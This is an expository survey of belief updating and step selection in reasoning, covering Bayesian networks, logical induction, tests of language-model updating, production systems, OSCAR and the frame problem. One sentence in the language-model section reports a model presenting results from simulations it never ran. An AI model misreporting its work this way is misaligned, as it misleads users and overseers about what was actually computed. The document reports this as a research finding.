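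If the two tests make their errors independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%. If something in the patient's blood causes false positives every time, the second test adds almost nothing. The arithmetic is mechanical, but someone has to judge whether the errors are independent.

The same calculation replaces line 7 of the post office example. Suppose the person was 95% sure that the office was closed, odds of 19 to 1, and thinks the neighbour's remark is 20 times as probable if the office is open as if it is closed. The odds that it is closed drop to 19 to 20, a probability of about 49%. If the person had been completely certain, the odds against "open" would have been infinite, and no remark could have changed them. Statisticians therefore advise against giving probability 0 or 1 to anything except statements that logic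 proves or refutes.

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final odds. Researchers can therefore easily test whether a person or a program updates by Bayes' rule.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule takes the evidence as certain. But suppose the line on the test strip is faint, and after looking at it closely the person is 70% sure that the result is positive. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the two possible updates, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one:

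$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \neg E),$$

where q is the new probability of E. After a positive result the probability of disease would be about 15.4%, and after a negative one about 0.1%. *Jeffrey's rule* therefore gives 0.7 × 15.4% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 11%.

If q is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary updating. For other values, it assumes that the faint line bears on the disease only through the test result. The 70% also has to be a final figure that already accounts for how rare positive results are, since the person should have given one a probability of just under 6% before looking.

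Jeffrey's rule provides no way to arrive at that 70%. Its result also depends on the order of the evidence, unlike that of Bayes' rule. Someone who first becomes 70% sure of a positive result and then, after a second look, 40% sure ends up at 40%, but would end up at 70% if the two looks came in the opposite order. One can avoid this by treating the strip's appearance as the evidence and applying Bayes' rule, but that requires estimating how often positive and negative strips look like that, which few people could do.

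### Networks of probabilities

With one hypothesis and one test, three numbers were enough. A realistic problem may involve dozens of connected statements, and the most direct method is to make a table that gives a probability to every combination of them. For 30 true-or-false statements, the table needs $2^{30}$ probabilities, more than a billion. Harman objected in *Change in View* that this requires far more probabilities than anyone could hold. The computer scientist Judea Pearl agreed that people do not store such a table. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), he observed that people quickly judge how one statement bears on another but struggle to judge the probability of a combination of many statements.

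A *Bayesian network* stores only the small judgements. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. The variables with arrows into a node are that node's *parents*. Once the values of the parents are known, no variable earlier in the diagram gives any further information about the node. For instance, if the person already knows whether the office is closed, knowing whether it is a holiday does not help to predict the neighbour's remark. The probability of any full combination is then a product of small factors:

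$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. Thirty variables with at most three parents each therefore need at most 240 numbers instead of a billion.

To update such a network, a program can pass small sets of numbers along the arrows, a method called *message passing*. Suppose the person half remembers that today is a holiday and gives it a probability of 50%. The office is closed at two o'clock with probability 90% on a holiday and 10% on other days. The neighbour would make her remark with probability 10% if the office is closed and 40% if it is open. She makes it, and the program does the following:

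1. It passes two numbers from "remark" to "closed": 0.1 if the office is closed, 0.4 if it is open.
2. It passes the holiday probabilities to "closed" and works out the chance of closure before the remark: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
3. At "closed" it multiplies the two sources, getting 0.05 for closed and 0.2 for open. Dividing by the total makes the office 20% likely to be closed.
4. It passes two numbers from "closed" up to "holiday": 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13 for a holiday, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.37 for an ordinary day. The probability of a holiday falls to 0.13/0.5, or 26%.

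One remark lowered two beliefs by different amounts, and each calculation used only numbers from neighbouring nodes. Pearl proved that this method gives the exact probabilities whenever the network has at most one path between any two nodes. If every node has its own processor, the update takes time proportional to the length of the longest path.

The arrows also capture a pattern that people find natural but that is awkward to write as a rule about single statements. A strike could also close the office. Strikes and holidays are unrelated, but once the person knows the office is closed, news of a strike makes a holiday less likely, because the strike already explains the closure.

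Loops can cause errors in simple message passing. Suppose a holiday affects both the opening hours and the traffic, and both affect whether the neighbour reaches the counter. The evidence from her remark then reaches "holiday" by two routes, and simple message passing counts it as two independent pieces of evidence. A program can remove the loops by merging variables into clusters, but each yes-or-no variable added to a cluster doubles the size of its table.

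The saving also depends on the order in which someone adds variables to the network. Pearl describes several coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins come first, the network needs only one arrow from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, every coin needs an arrow from the detector and from all earlier coins, because when the detector has gone off and the earlier coins show tails, the remaining coins are more likely to show heads. Pearl thought that people avoid these extra arrows by ordering things from cause to effect.

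Even in the better order, a detector with 30 coins has 30 parents and would need a billion numbers again. Designers avoid this by assuming a standard pattern such as the "noisy OR", in which each cause can trigger the effect on its own with some probability. The noisy OR needs about one number per cause. In each case an expert has to judge which variables influence which, and which pattern fits. Pearl's method guarantees that the resulting probabilities are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

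### When the calculation takes too long

Even a compactly stored network can be slow to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, so a method that always finished in polynomial time would yield polynomial-time methods for an enormous class of search problems and settle the P versus NP question. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the calculation is hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle.

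In the three-pigeon example, six coin flips decide the six letters, a1 to c2. Each of the nine clauses gets a node that is true exactly when the clause is, and a final node is true only when all nine are. Since no arrangement of the pigeons works, the final node has probability 0. If one arrangement worked, the final node's probability would be at least 1/64. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

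Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a percentage of the true value. Given a set of logical clauses, one can design a network in which the probability in question is 0 if the clauses cannot all be true and at least 1/2 if they can. An estimate accurate to within 0.2 is then enough to tell which is the case. Programs that use random numbers cannot quickly approximate the probabilities in every network either, unless such programs can also quickly solve every problem in NP.

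These theorems are about the hardest networks. In 1997, Dagum and Luby showed that random sampling gives good approximations in polynomial time for a large class of easier ones, in which no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the values of its parents. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". The nodes that encode the pigeon puzzle can express logic because their parents fully determine their values. A network whose variables all depend only loosely on their parents cannot encode such a puzzle.

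Programs that sample avoid the full calculation by simulating the network many times and counting the results. For the disease, a program could simulate 100,000 people and give each of them two tests. About 1,060 would test positive twice, and about 810 of those would have the disease, which gives roughly the 77% from before. Chance would typically move this estimate by about one percentage point. To halve that error, the program has to simulate four times as many people.

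Nearly 99% of the simulated people contributed nothing, because their results did not match the evidence. With 30 independent findings that each occur half the time, only about one simulation in a billion would match. Other methods start from one combination of values that fits the evidence and change one variable at a time. They waste fewer samples, but can stay among similar combinations for a very long time when some links are nearly certain. In such cases a user may have no reliable way to tell how far off the estimate is. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that determining whether any finite number of samples is enough for a given relative accuracy is NP-hard, because it requires knowing whether the true probability is zero.

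### Probabilities for unproved theorems

Bayes' rule also requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and no amount of sampling removes this requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating any digits. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

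Real reasoners can be uncertain because they lack an observation or because they have not finished thinking. Someone who watches a computer run a known program may not know its output because they have not seen the input, or because they have not had time to work out the result. Bayes' rule covers only the first kind of uncertainty. In 2016 mathematicians had much evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, and most believed it. An ideal Bayesian would have given it probability 1 even then, because it follows from the axioms of mathematics, as the Lean proof of November 2026 showed. No program could do this for every statement, because it would have to decide which statements are provable.

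Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a standard that a real program could meet. They started from an older argument about betting, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a person gives probability 70% to "the office is open" and 40% to "the office is closed". They should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the office is open, and 40 cents for one worth $1 if it is closed. The two tickets cost $1.10 together, but they always return exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and a person whose probabilities obey the laws of probability is safe from it.

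But a reasoner would have to know all logical relations between statements to be safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for protection only against bettors with limited computing power. In their imagined market, each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow theorem-proving program adds to the list of proved statements.

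Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, considering every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

Many desirable properties of the prices follow from that one condition. The proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some simple trader could get rich. If the price of a share kept moving forever between below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a round, so the price must converge. If the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" well under 10 cents for later and later digits, a trader could profit by buying all those shares, since about a tenth would pay out. The price therefore approaches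 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits. In the long run, prices also become consistent with the logical relations between statements, often well before the theorem-proving program has reached them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote a program that meets the condition. On day n, it takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, gives them limited budgets and combines their trades into a single order. It then tries one set of prices after another until it finds one at which the order can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the statements turn out. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined traders never gain more than a dollar.

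Suitable prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. With a single share, if the traders want to buy at every price, the program can charge the full $1, so they cannot profit. If they want to sell at every price, it can set the price to zero. Otherwise, there is a price in between at which they do not want to trade.

The program is fully explicit, but it requires too much computation to be practical because it searches blindly through possible prices for a growing number of traders. Nobody can compute in general how long a provable statement will take to reach, say, 99%, for the same reason that nobody can compute how long to wait for a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the program does not select what to think about.

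### How well language models update

A language model's answers might change with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, even though no one programmed the rule into it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer and then learned which flight the customer preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 customers had fixed, hidden preferences about these features. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

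For comparison, they wrote a program that started with all 624 sets of preferences equally likely and applied Bayes' rule after each choice. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model, stayed at 37%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger one, went from 45% to 51%, and people from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step first did not help much.

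Qiu and colleagues then gave three small models extra training. Some copies of each model trained on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the correct flight, and others trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of final choices that were correct. The last two rows are tasks that the models had not trained on.

| Model and task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
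|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

The models learned more from educated guesses than from correct answers, probably because nothing in the early rounds of the conversation determines the correct flight, so an example that shows it gives the model no pattern to learn. The Bayesian program's guess always depends on the evidence so far. The web shopping result matters most for practical use, because the range of possible preferences in web shopping is too large for anyone to write the Bayesian program easily.

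A model can match a Bayesian program's choices without calculating the way the program does. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same choice as the program in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When it disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely than the other model's did.

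The researchers then fitted simple formulas that estimate the program's beliefs about the customer from the numbers inside the network. The estimates were fairly accurate from the middle layers on, and more accurate for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. Altering the internal numbers to insert a different prior only partly changed the recommendations, and no single layer or word position accounted for the effect. So the network contains something like a belief, which partly determines its recommendations. If the rule is Bayes' rule, this falls well short of the exact application that Lawrence and Maasch require.

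More recent models do much better when they can work at length. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked for Dutch books by asking models for the probabilities of related events. A model might, for example, give a film a higher probability of scoring above 95% than above 90%. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they found contradictions in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of error. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

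They then gave the models proteins to classify in five invented worlds, each with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt stated all the probabilities, so there was a correct answer, and no model could have memorised it because the worlds were invented. They also used a version of twenty questions about animals to test whether the models' updates agreed with their own stated judgements.

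When the models didn't write out their reasoning before answering, all of them gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability by the end than a Bayesian program did. With written reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact probabilities for the proteins, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program. Its remaining errors were arithmetic slips. The models often spent thousands of words rechecking a correct result.

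A harder version had no exact formula, so the answer required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct sampling program and matched the Bayesian program. In that set-up, the learned system selects the method and an explicit program executes it, as with AlphaProof's network and Lean.

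Models do not always update well when the evidence comes as a story. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which models decided over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, so the order mattered. The effect persisted even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

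Consistency alone is also a weak standard. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude gave after seeing evidence with those implied by their own earlier estimates, and finds them close. But in one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning it assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. An infinite ratio turns any prior above zero into certainty, so being consistent takes no skill.

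A model's updates are easier to check when it writes its beliefs down. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training examples in which a model writes out a Bayesian teacher's current probabilities before acting. Qiu and colleagues had already asked their models to rate a customer's preferences from 1 to 5 and let an ordinary program pick the flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the model to pick the flight.

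### Where priors and hypotheses come from

All of these rules require someone to supply the starting probabilities. In the disease test, the 15% answer depends on the 1% base rate. If 10% of people had the disease, one positive result would mean a 67% chance of having it. If 0.1% had it, the chance would be less than 2%. Medical records may contain the base rate, but a doctor still has to decide which group the patient belongs to. For example, the rate may be 1% in the whole population and 10% among people with a cough.

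Further evidence reduces the disagreement. After four independent positive results, someone who started at 0.1% and someone who started at 10% would both be at least 99% sure. This convergence requires that neither started at zero and that both accept the same likelihoods. When evidence is scarce, the prior may determine the conclusion.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely, as the Bayesian program in the flight experiment did, still involves a choice, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. The chance that the office is open is 50% if the list is "open" and "closed", but it drops to a third if the list is "open", "closed for a holiday" and "closed by a strike", though nobody has learned anything.

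In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a more principled starting point. He treated every computer program that could generate the observations as a hypothesis and gave shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional binary digit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the resulting predictor does as well as any computable one, apart from a constant amount of error. But it is uncomputable, and the weights depend on the programming language, since a program's length varies from one language to another.

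Likelihoods are assumptions too. Qiu and colleagues repeated the flight task with 500 human participants as customers. Their Bayesian program assumed that customers always choose according to fixed preferences and that all preferences are equally common. But people sometimes chose against the preferences they had stated, and most liked cheap flights. The program applied Bayes' rule correctly to these mistaken assumptions, and the language models trained on its guesses were more accurate than it was.

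The most serious gap is that Bayes' rule cannot add a hypothesis that nobody has listed. The person at the post office has been weighing whether the office is closed and whether the neighbour is joking, but the neighbour may have bought her stamps at a supermarket counter. In that case she is telling the truth and the office is closed, and nothing in the original reasoning was wrong. Bayes' rule can only move probability between listed hypotheses, and a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. Once the person thinks of the supermarket, they have to use judgement to shift probability to it from the other explanations.

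*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) applies a similar point to language models. Small networks trained on controlled tasks can come close to exact Bayesian predictions, but that does not explain how a system comes to understand the hypotheses it weighs. People have usually supplied the hypotheses, as experts did when they chose the diseases and symptoms for early medical programs. Filbry and colleagues let the models supply them in a game of twenty questions. Since nobody could list every animal in advance, the model dropped some candidates and proposed new ones after each answer. The researchers acknowledge that this departs from strict Bayesian updating, which would have required a complete list of animals, with a probability for each, before the first question.

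## Deciding which step to take next

Few inferences are safer than the one from P and Q to "P and Q", but a program that made it at every opportunity would be useless, because almost none of the true conjunctions it produced would be worth having. From ten facts, it would form 45 conjunctions in the first round. Pairing all the facts and conjunctions it then had would give 1,485, and one more round would give over a million.

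Every step is valid, but the program has no way to select the useful ones. Researchers tried to write rules for selecting them long before AlphaProof used a trained network to do it.

### Match, choose, act

Their usual tool was the *production system*. Its *working memory* is a list of statements about the current situation and goal. Each of its *production rules* pairs some conditions with an action, and the system may carry out the action only when working memory meets the conditions. Suppose working memory contains "the goal is to post the parcel", "today is a public holiday" and "it is past noon", and there are four rules:

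1. If today is a public holiday, add "the office closes at noon".
2. If the goal is to post the parcel, walk to the office.
3. If the office closes at noon and it is past noon, add "the office is closed".
4. If the goal is to post the parcel and the office is closed, wait until tomorrow.

On the first cycle, rules 1 and 2 both match, so the system must choose one. Choosing rule 2 sends the person on a wasted walk. If the system chooses rule 1, it adds the new statement and starts the next cycle, in which rule 3 also matches. After rule 3 fires, rule 4 matches too. (Most systems stop a rule from firing twice on the same statements, because otherwise rule 1 could keep firing forever.) All four rules are reasonable, but the person stays at home only if the system passes over rule 2 three times.

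The policy for choosing among matching rules is called *conflict resolution*. One common policy favours the rule that uses the newest statement. It picks rule 3 and then rule 4, but it cannot settle the first cycle, when all the statements are equally old. Favouring the rule with the most conditions gives the same result here. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014) describes a rebuilt version of ACT-R, a well-known system, that lets users swap the policy without changing the rest. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) found that some systems always take the top-scoring action, while others choose by probability. Scores were based on relevance, utility or even simulated emotion, and few systems used the same set of mechanisms.

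### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon, who had helped build the Logic Theorist, looked for a way to choose steps that would work on many kinds of problem. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) introduced the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Using *means-ends analysis*, GPS compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and looked up a rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the rule did not apply yet, making it apply became a subgoal.

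*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run on a logic exercise. GPS had to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where → stands for "if … then":

1. The two main parts are in the wrong order. A rule for swapping them gives (¬P → Q) ∧ R.
2. The left part has → where the target has ∨. GPS considers a rule that exchanges "or" for "and", but that rule needs an "or" to work on. GPS would first have to turn → into ∨, the same difference it started with, so it rejects this subgoal as no easier than the earlier one.
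3. Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P ∨ Q) ∧ R.
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives the target.

The rejection in step 2 followed a written rule, but people had to supply the list of differences, their order of difficulty and the table linking each difference to rules. With those in place, the same strategy worked on logic and puzzles. GPS never solved real-world problems, for which nobody had such a table.

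Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) also regarded a program like this as a theory of human thinking. They proposed to explain behaviour by "a program of primitive information processes" that generates it. Such a theory can be proved wrong, because it predicts which problems someone with that program will solve and how long each will take.

In 1976 Newell and Simon generalised the approach into the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and delete expressions. According to the hypothesis, anything capable of general intelligent action is such a system, and any such system that is large enough can be organised to act intelligently. Organising it this way requires a method for choosing each step. Newell and Simon proposed heuristic search, which uses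 knowledge about the problem to try promising expressions first.

### How ACT-R and Soar choose

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed set of memories and processes that people use to model many different tasks. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R mainly to model human thinking. John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar, which grew out of GPS and is designed more for general AI agents. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) describes both as cycles that select and carry out one internal action at a time.

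ACT-R compares its rules with a small, fixed set of slots called buffers. When several rules match, it favours the one with the highest *utility*, a number that it learns from experience. After a reward, it adjusts the utility of every rule that has fired since the last one:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(R - U_{\text{old}}),$$

where α sets the speed of learning and R is the reward minus the seconds between the rule's firing and the reward. Suppose "phone the office first" has a utility of 5 and leads to a reward of 10 two seconds later. With α at 0.2, its utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6. ACT-R also adds a little random noise to the utilities, so a slightly worse rule sometimes wins.

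Soar uses separate rules to propose actions, called operators, to compare them, and to carry out the chosen one. A comparison rule can mark an operator as better than another, as a last resort, or as one to reject. If these preferences do not single out an operator, Soar reaches an *impasse*. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists ties, conflicts, rejections and missing choices as types of impasse.

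Soar treats an impasse as a new problem. If "phone" and "walk" tie, it opens a *substate* to decide which to prefer, and it selects operators there in the same way. It might simulate both and find that phoning takes less time. Soar then closes the substate and stores a new rule that prefers phoning in such situations, which prevents the impasse next time. This process is called *chunking*. ACT-R also merges rules that fire one after the other, but it has to learn a merged rule repeatedly before using it. Soar normally needs to learn a rule only once, and Laird reports that his group had to change this to match human learning closely.

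In both systems a person can read the rules, but some of the numbers used to choose between them are learned from experience. A person can tell from a utility of 5.6 how well a rule has done, but not why. Laird notes that modellers often write rules to compute the rewards, which is a problem when a new task requires new reward rules.

### Skills as machine code

A production rule is still quite a large step. In an experiment where people respond to each letter with a particular finger, the rule "when a letter appears, recall which finger goes with it" checks the task, checks for a letter and sends two items to memory. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) breaks such rules down into operations that only compare or copy single items.

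His model has a workspace of 31 slots, which connect it to vision, memory, movement and so on. A primitive operation can check whether a slot is empty, check whether two slots hold the same item, or copy an item from one slot to another. The model can read from 24 slots and write to 21, which makes 504 copying operations. The only other operations are 1,188 comparisons and one that loads the constants for a task, such as the word "press". None of these operations is specific to letters or fingers.

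Taatgen compares primitive steps to machine code, the small set of instructions built into a computer's processor. A processor's instructions stay the same, but his model merges operations that often occur together into larger ones. There are 1.4 million possible pairs, most of them useless, and practice strengthens the ones that keep recurring. A merged operation can then help with a different task. For example, counting from 2 to 5 means recalling the next number until it matches 5. Answering "is a canary an animal?" means recalling the next broader category, first bird and then animal, until it matches the one in the question. Because the two tasks are so similar, a model that has learned to count already has most of what it needs to answer the question.

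To test the theory, Taatgen used a 1985 experiment by Mark Singley and John Anderson. People who had never used a text editor worked with one for three hours a day over six days, and some switched editors along the way. The editors were ED and EDT, which showed one line at a time, and Emacs, which showed a whole screen. People who started on ED needed 115 seconds per edit on the first day. On day 3, people who switched to ED after two days of EDT needed 46 seconds, and people who had used ED all along needed 44. Two days of EDT therefore improved people's speed on ED by 69 seconds per edit, which is 97% of the 71-second improvement from two days of ED itself.

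Singley and Anderson had explained transfer by counting the production rules that two editors share. The table compares their predictions with Taatgen's, for the time people spent planning:

| Planning stage and switch | People | Shared rules | Primitive operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line, ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line, EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line, ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
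| Changing the line, ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line, EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line, ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Taatgen's model comes closer in five rows and ties in one. The largest gain is for Emacs, which shares few complete rules with the other editors but many parts of rules. This is good evidence that skills have parts smaller than a production rule, but not that Taatgen has found the right ones. He knew the results when he built the model, and his program reorders the steps of each task to increase their overlap, assuming that people do the same. The theory also predicts transfer between tasks that look nothing alike, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

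Instructions in memory determine the order of the operations, and the model has to recall the right instruction at the right moment. Taatgen set the links in memory so that instructions whose conditions fit the situation are the easiest to recall. He admits that this is a "short-cut" and writes that something more principled should replace it. The model breaks execution down further than ACT-R or Soar, but Taatgen arranged much of the selection of instructions himself.

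### OSCAR's queue

*OSCAR* describes a program that the philosopher John Pollock built to draw conclusions from very incomplete knowledge and take them back. Some of its reasons guarantee their conclusions, as modus ponens does, while others only support them. For example, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is red.

Two types of *defeater* can overturn a conclusion of the weaker kind. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable colleague saying that a thing that looks red is not red. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the original reason doesn't support the conclusion. For example, if the thing is under a red lamp, its looking red is no evidence that it is red, though it may still be red.

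In the post office example, the neighbour's remark rebuts the conclusion that the office is closed. If OSCAR gives her remark more strength than the belief about holiday hours, "open" defeats "closed". If OSCAR then learns that she likes practical jokes, this undercuts the step from her remark to "open". Nothing now defeats "closed", so OSCAR accepts it again. When two equally reliable people contradict each other and there is no other evidence, OSCAR accepts neither claim.

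To choose its next step, OSCAR keeps a queue. *Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the program's manual, calls the queue its basic control structure. Inferences wait there in an order that depends on how well supported the premises are and how much the answer matters. OSCAR also works from both ends. Suppose it knows A, B and "if B then C", and the question is whether "(A or D) and (C or E)" is true:

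1. The target is an "and" statement, so OSCAR lists both halves as things to prove.
2. Working forwards, it derives C from B and "if B then C".
3. "A or D" would follow from A, which it has, so it writes down "A or D".
4. "C or E" would follow from C, which it now has, so it writes that down too.
5. It joins the halves.

OSCAR joins statements with "and" only when it is looking for the combined statement, which keeps it from generating masses of useless conjunctions. Pollock reports testing OSCAR against Otter, a leading resolution prover of the 1990s, on 212 problems chosen by Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a standard problem library. OSCAR was 40 times faster on average. It solved 16 problems that Otter could not, while Otter solved three that OSCAR could not. The result supports reasoning from both the premises and the goal, but the test covered only deduction, not how well OSCAR weighs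 uncertain reasons.

Because OSCAR reasons with defeaters, it can never confirm that it has finished. It may find a defeater later even if it receives no new information, whereas a resolution prover can stop once it finds a proof, because more reasoning will not undo it. Pollock showed that, in an ideal run, the status of every conclusion eventually settles, but no program can determine in general when that has happened. OSCAR therefore acts on the conclusions that are undefeated at the time.

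A reasoning system has to keep working out which of its conclusions still stand. *Epistemic Cognition* gives timings for a small puzzle with four possible outcomes. Four unconnected copies of the puzzle have 4⁴ = 256 combined outcomes, and computing those took 311 seconds. OSCAR took 0.35 seconds when it handled the copies separately.

### The frame problem

A queue can rank only the inferences on it, so after any event, something must first determine which beliefs to reconsider. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this problem in 1969 as a difficulty with notation, which *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) calls a "technical annoyance".

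Suppose a program has one statement about how painting changes an object's colour and another about how moving changes its position. It paints a red box blue and then moves it to the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the program can deduce that the box is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither statement rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Someone could add a statement that it doesn't, but a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such statements.

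The remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Ordinary deduction cannot express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers developed logics that can express it, and Pollock built his own solution from undercutting defeaters. According to the encyclopedia, this technical problem is "more-or-less solved".

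Philosophers saw a larger problem in how a robot decides which of its beliefs to check after it acts. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it has to update the position of the cup and of any spoon inside it, but not the position of the teapot or the date. A robot with a few hundred beliefs could check them all after every movement, but one with as many beliefs as a person could not, so it should check only the relevant ones. Which beliefs are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now empty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would need a wider context, and so on without end.

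Fast access to memory does not solve the problem of choosing the next step. A search engine can search billions of pages and find every one that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter.

### Fodor's argument from the whole

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, had done much to establish the view that thinking is computation on sentence-like symbols. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that this view fails for general reasoning and planning. His example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, set the argument out in ten lines, which come down to these:

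1. How much a belief complicates a plan or theory matters to thinking.
2. A computational step responds only to the form of a belief, and the form is the same wherever the belief occurs.
3. If complexity depended on a feature that is the same everywhere, the belief would add the same amount to every plan.
4. But the same belief adds a lot to one plan and almost nothing to another.
5. So thinking is not just computation on forms.

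Ludwig and Schneider reply that the argument defeats itself because one of its premises conflicts with Fodor's own definitions. Fodor defines a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much it complicates any given theory. A fixed property can determine this and still have different effects in different theories. For example, the clause ¬Holiday(today) has the same form in every list, but it leads to a contradiction in one resolution step in a list that contains Holiday(today), and to nothing in many other lists.

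So local steps can compute a property of the whole, provided there are enough of them. The remaining difficulty is computing time. A program with a million beliefs can compare a new one with each of them, but there are about 500 billion pairs of beliefs, and no computer could check all the larger groups. OSCAR saved time by splitting its puzzle into unconnected parts. Fodor held that in deciding what to believe, as in science, anything may turn out to be relevant to anything else. If so, nobody can know beforehand where to split the problem.

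One reply is to use rules of thumb, such as the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates what the action directly changes and leaves everything else alone. It takes little computation, and most symbolic AI programs have used some version of it. But it misses what happens to the spoon, so it can't guarantee that the robot's beliefs are up to date.

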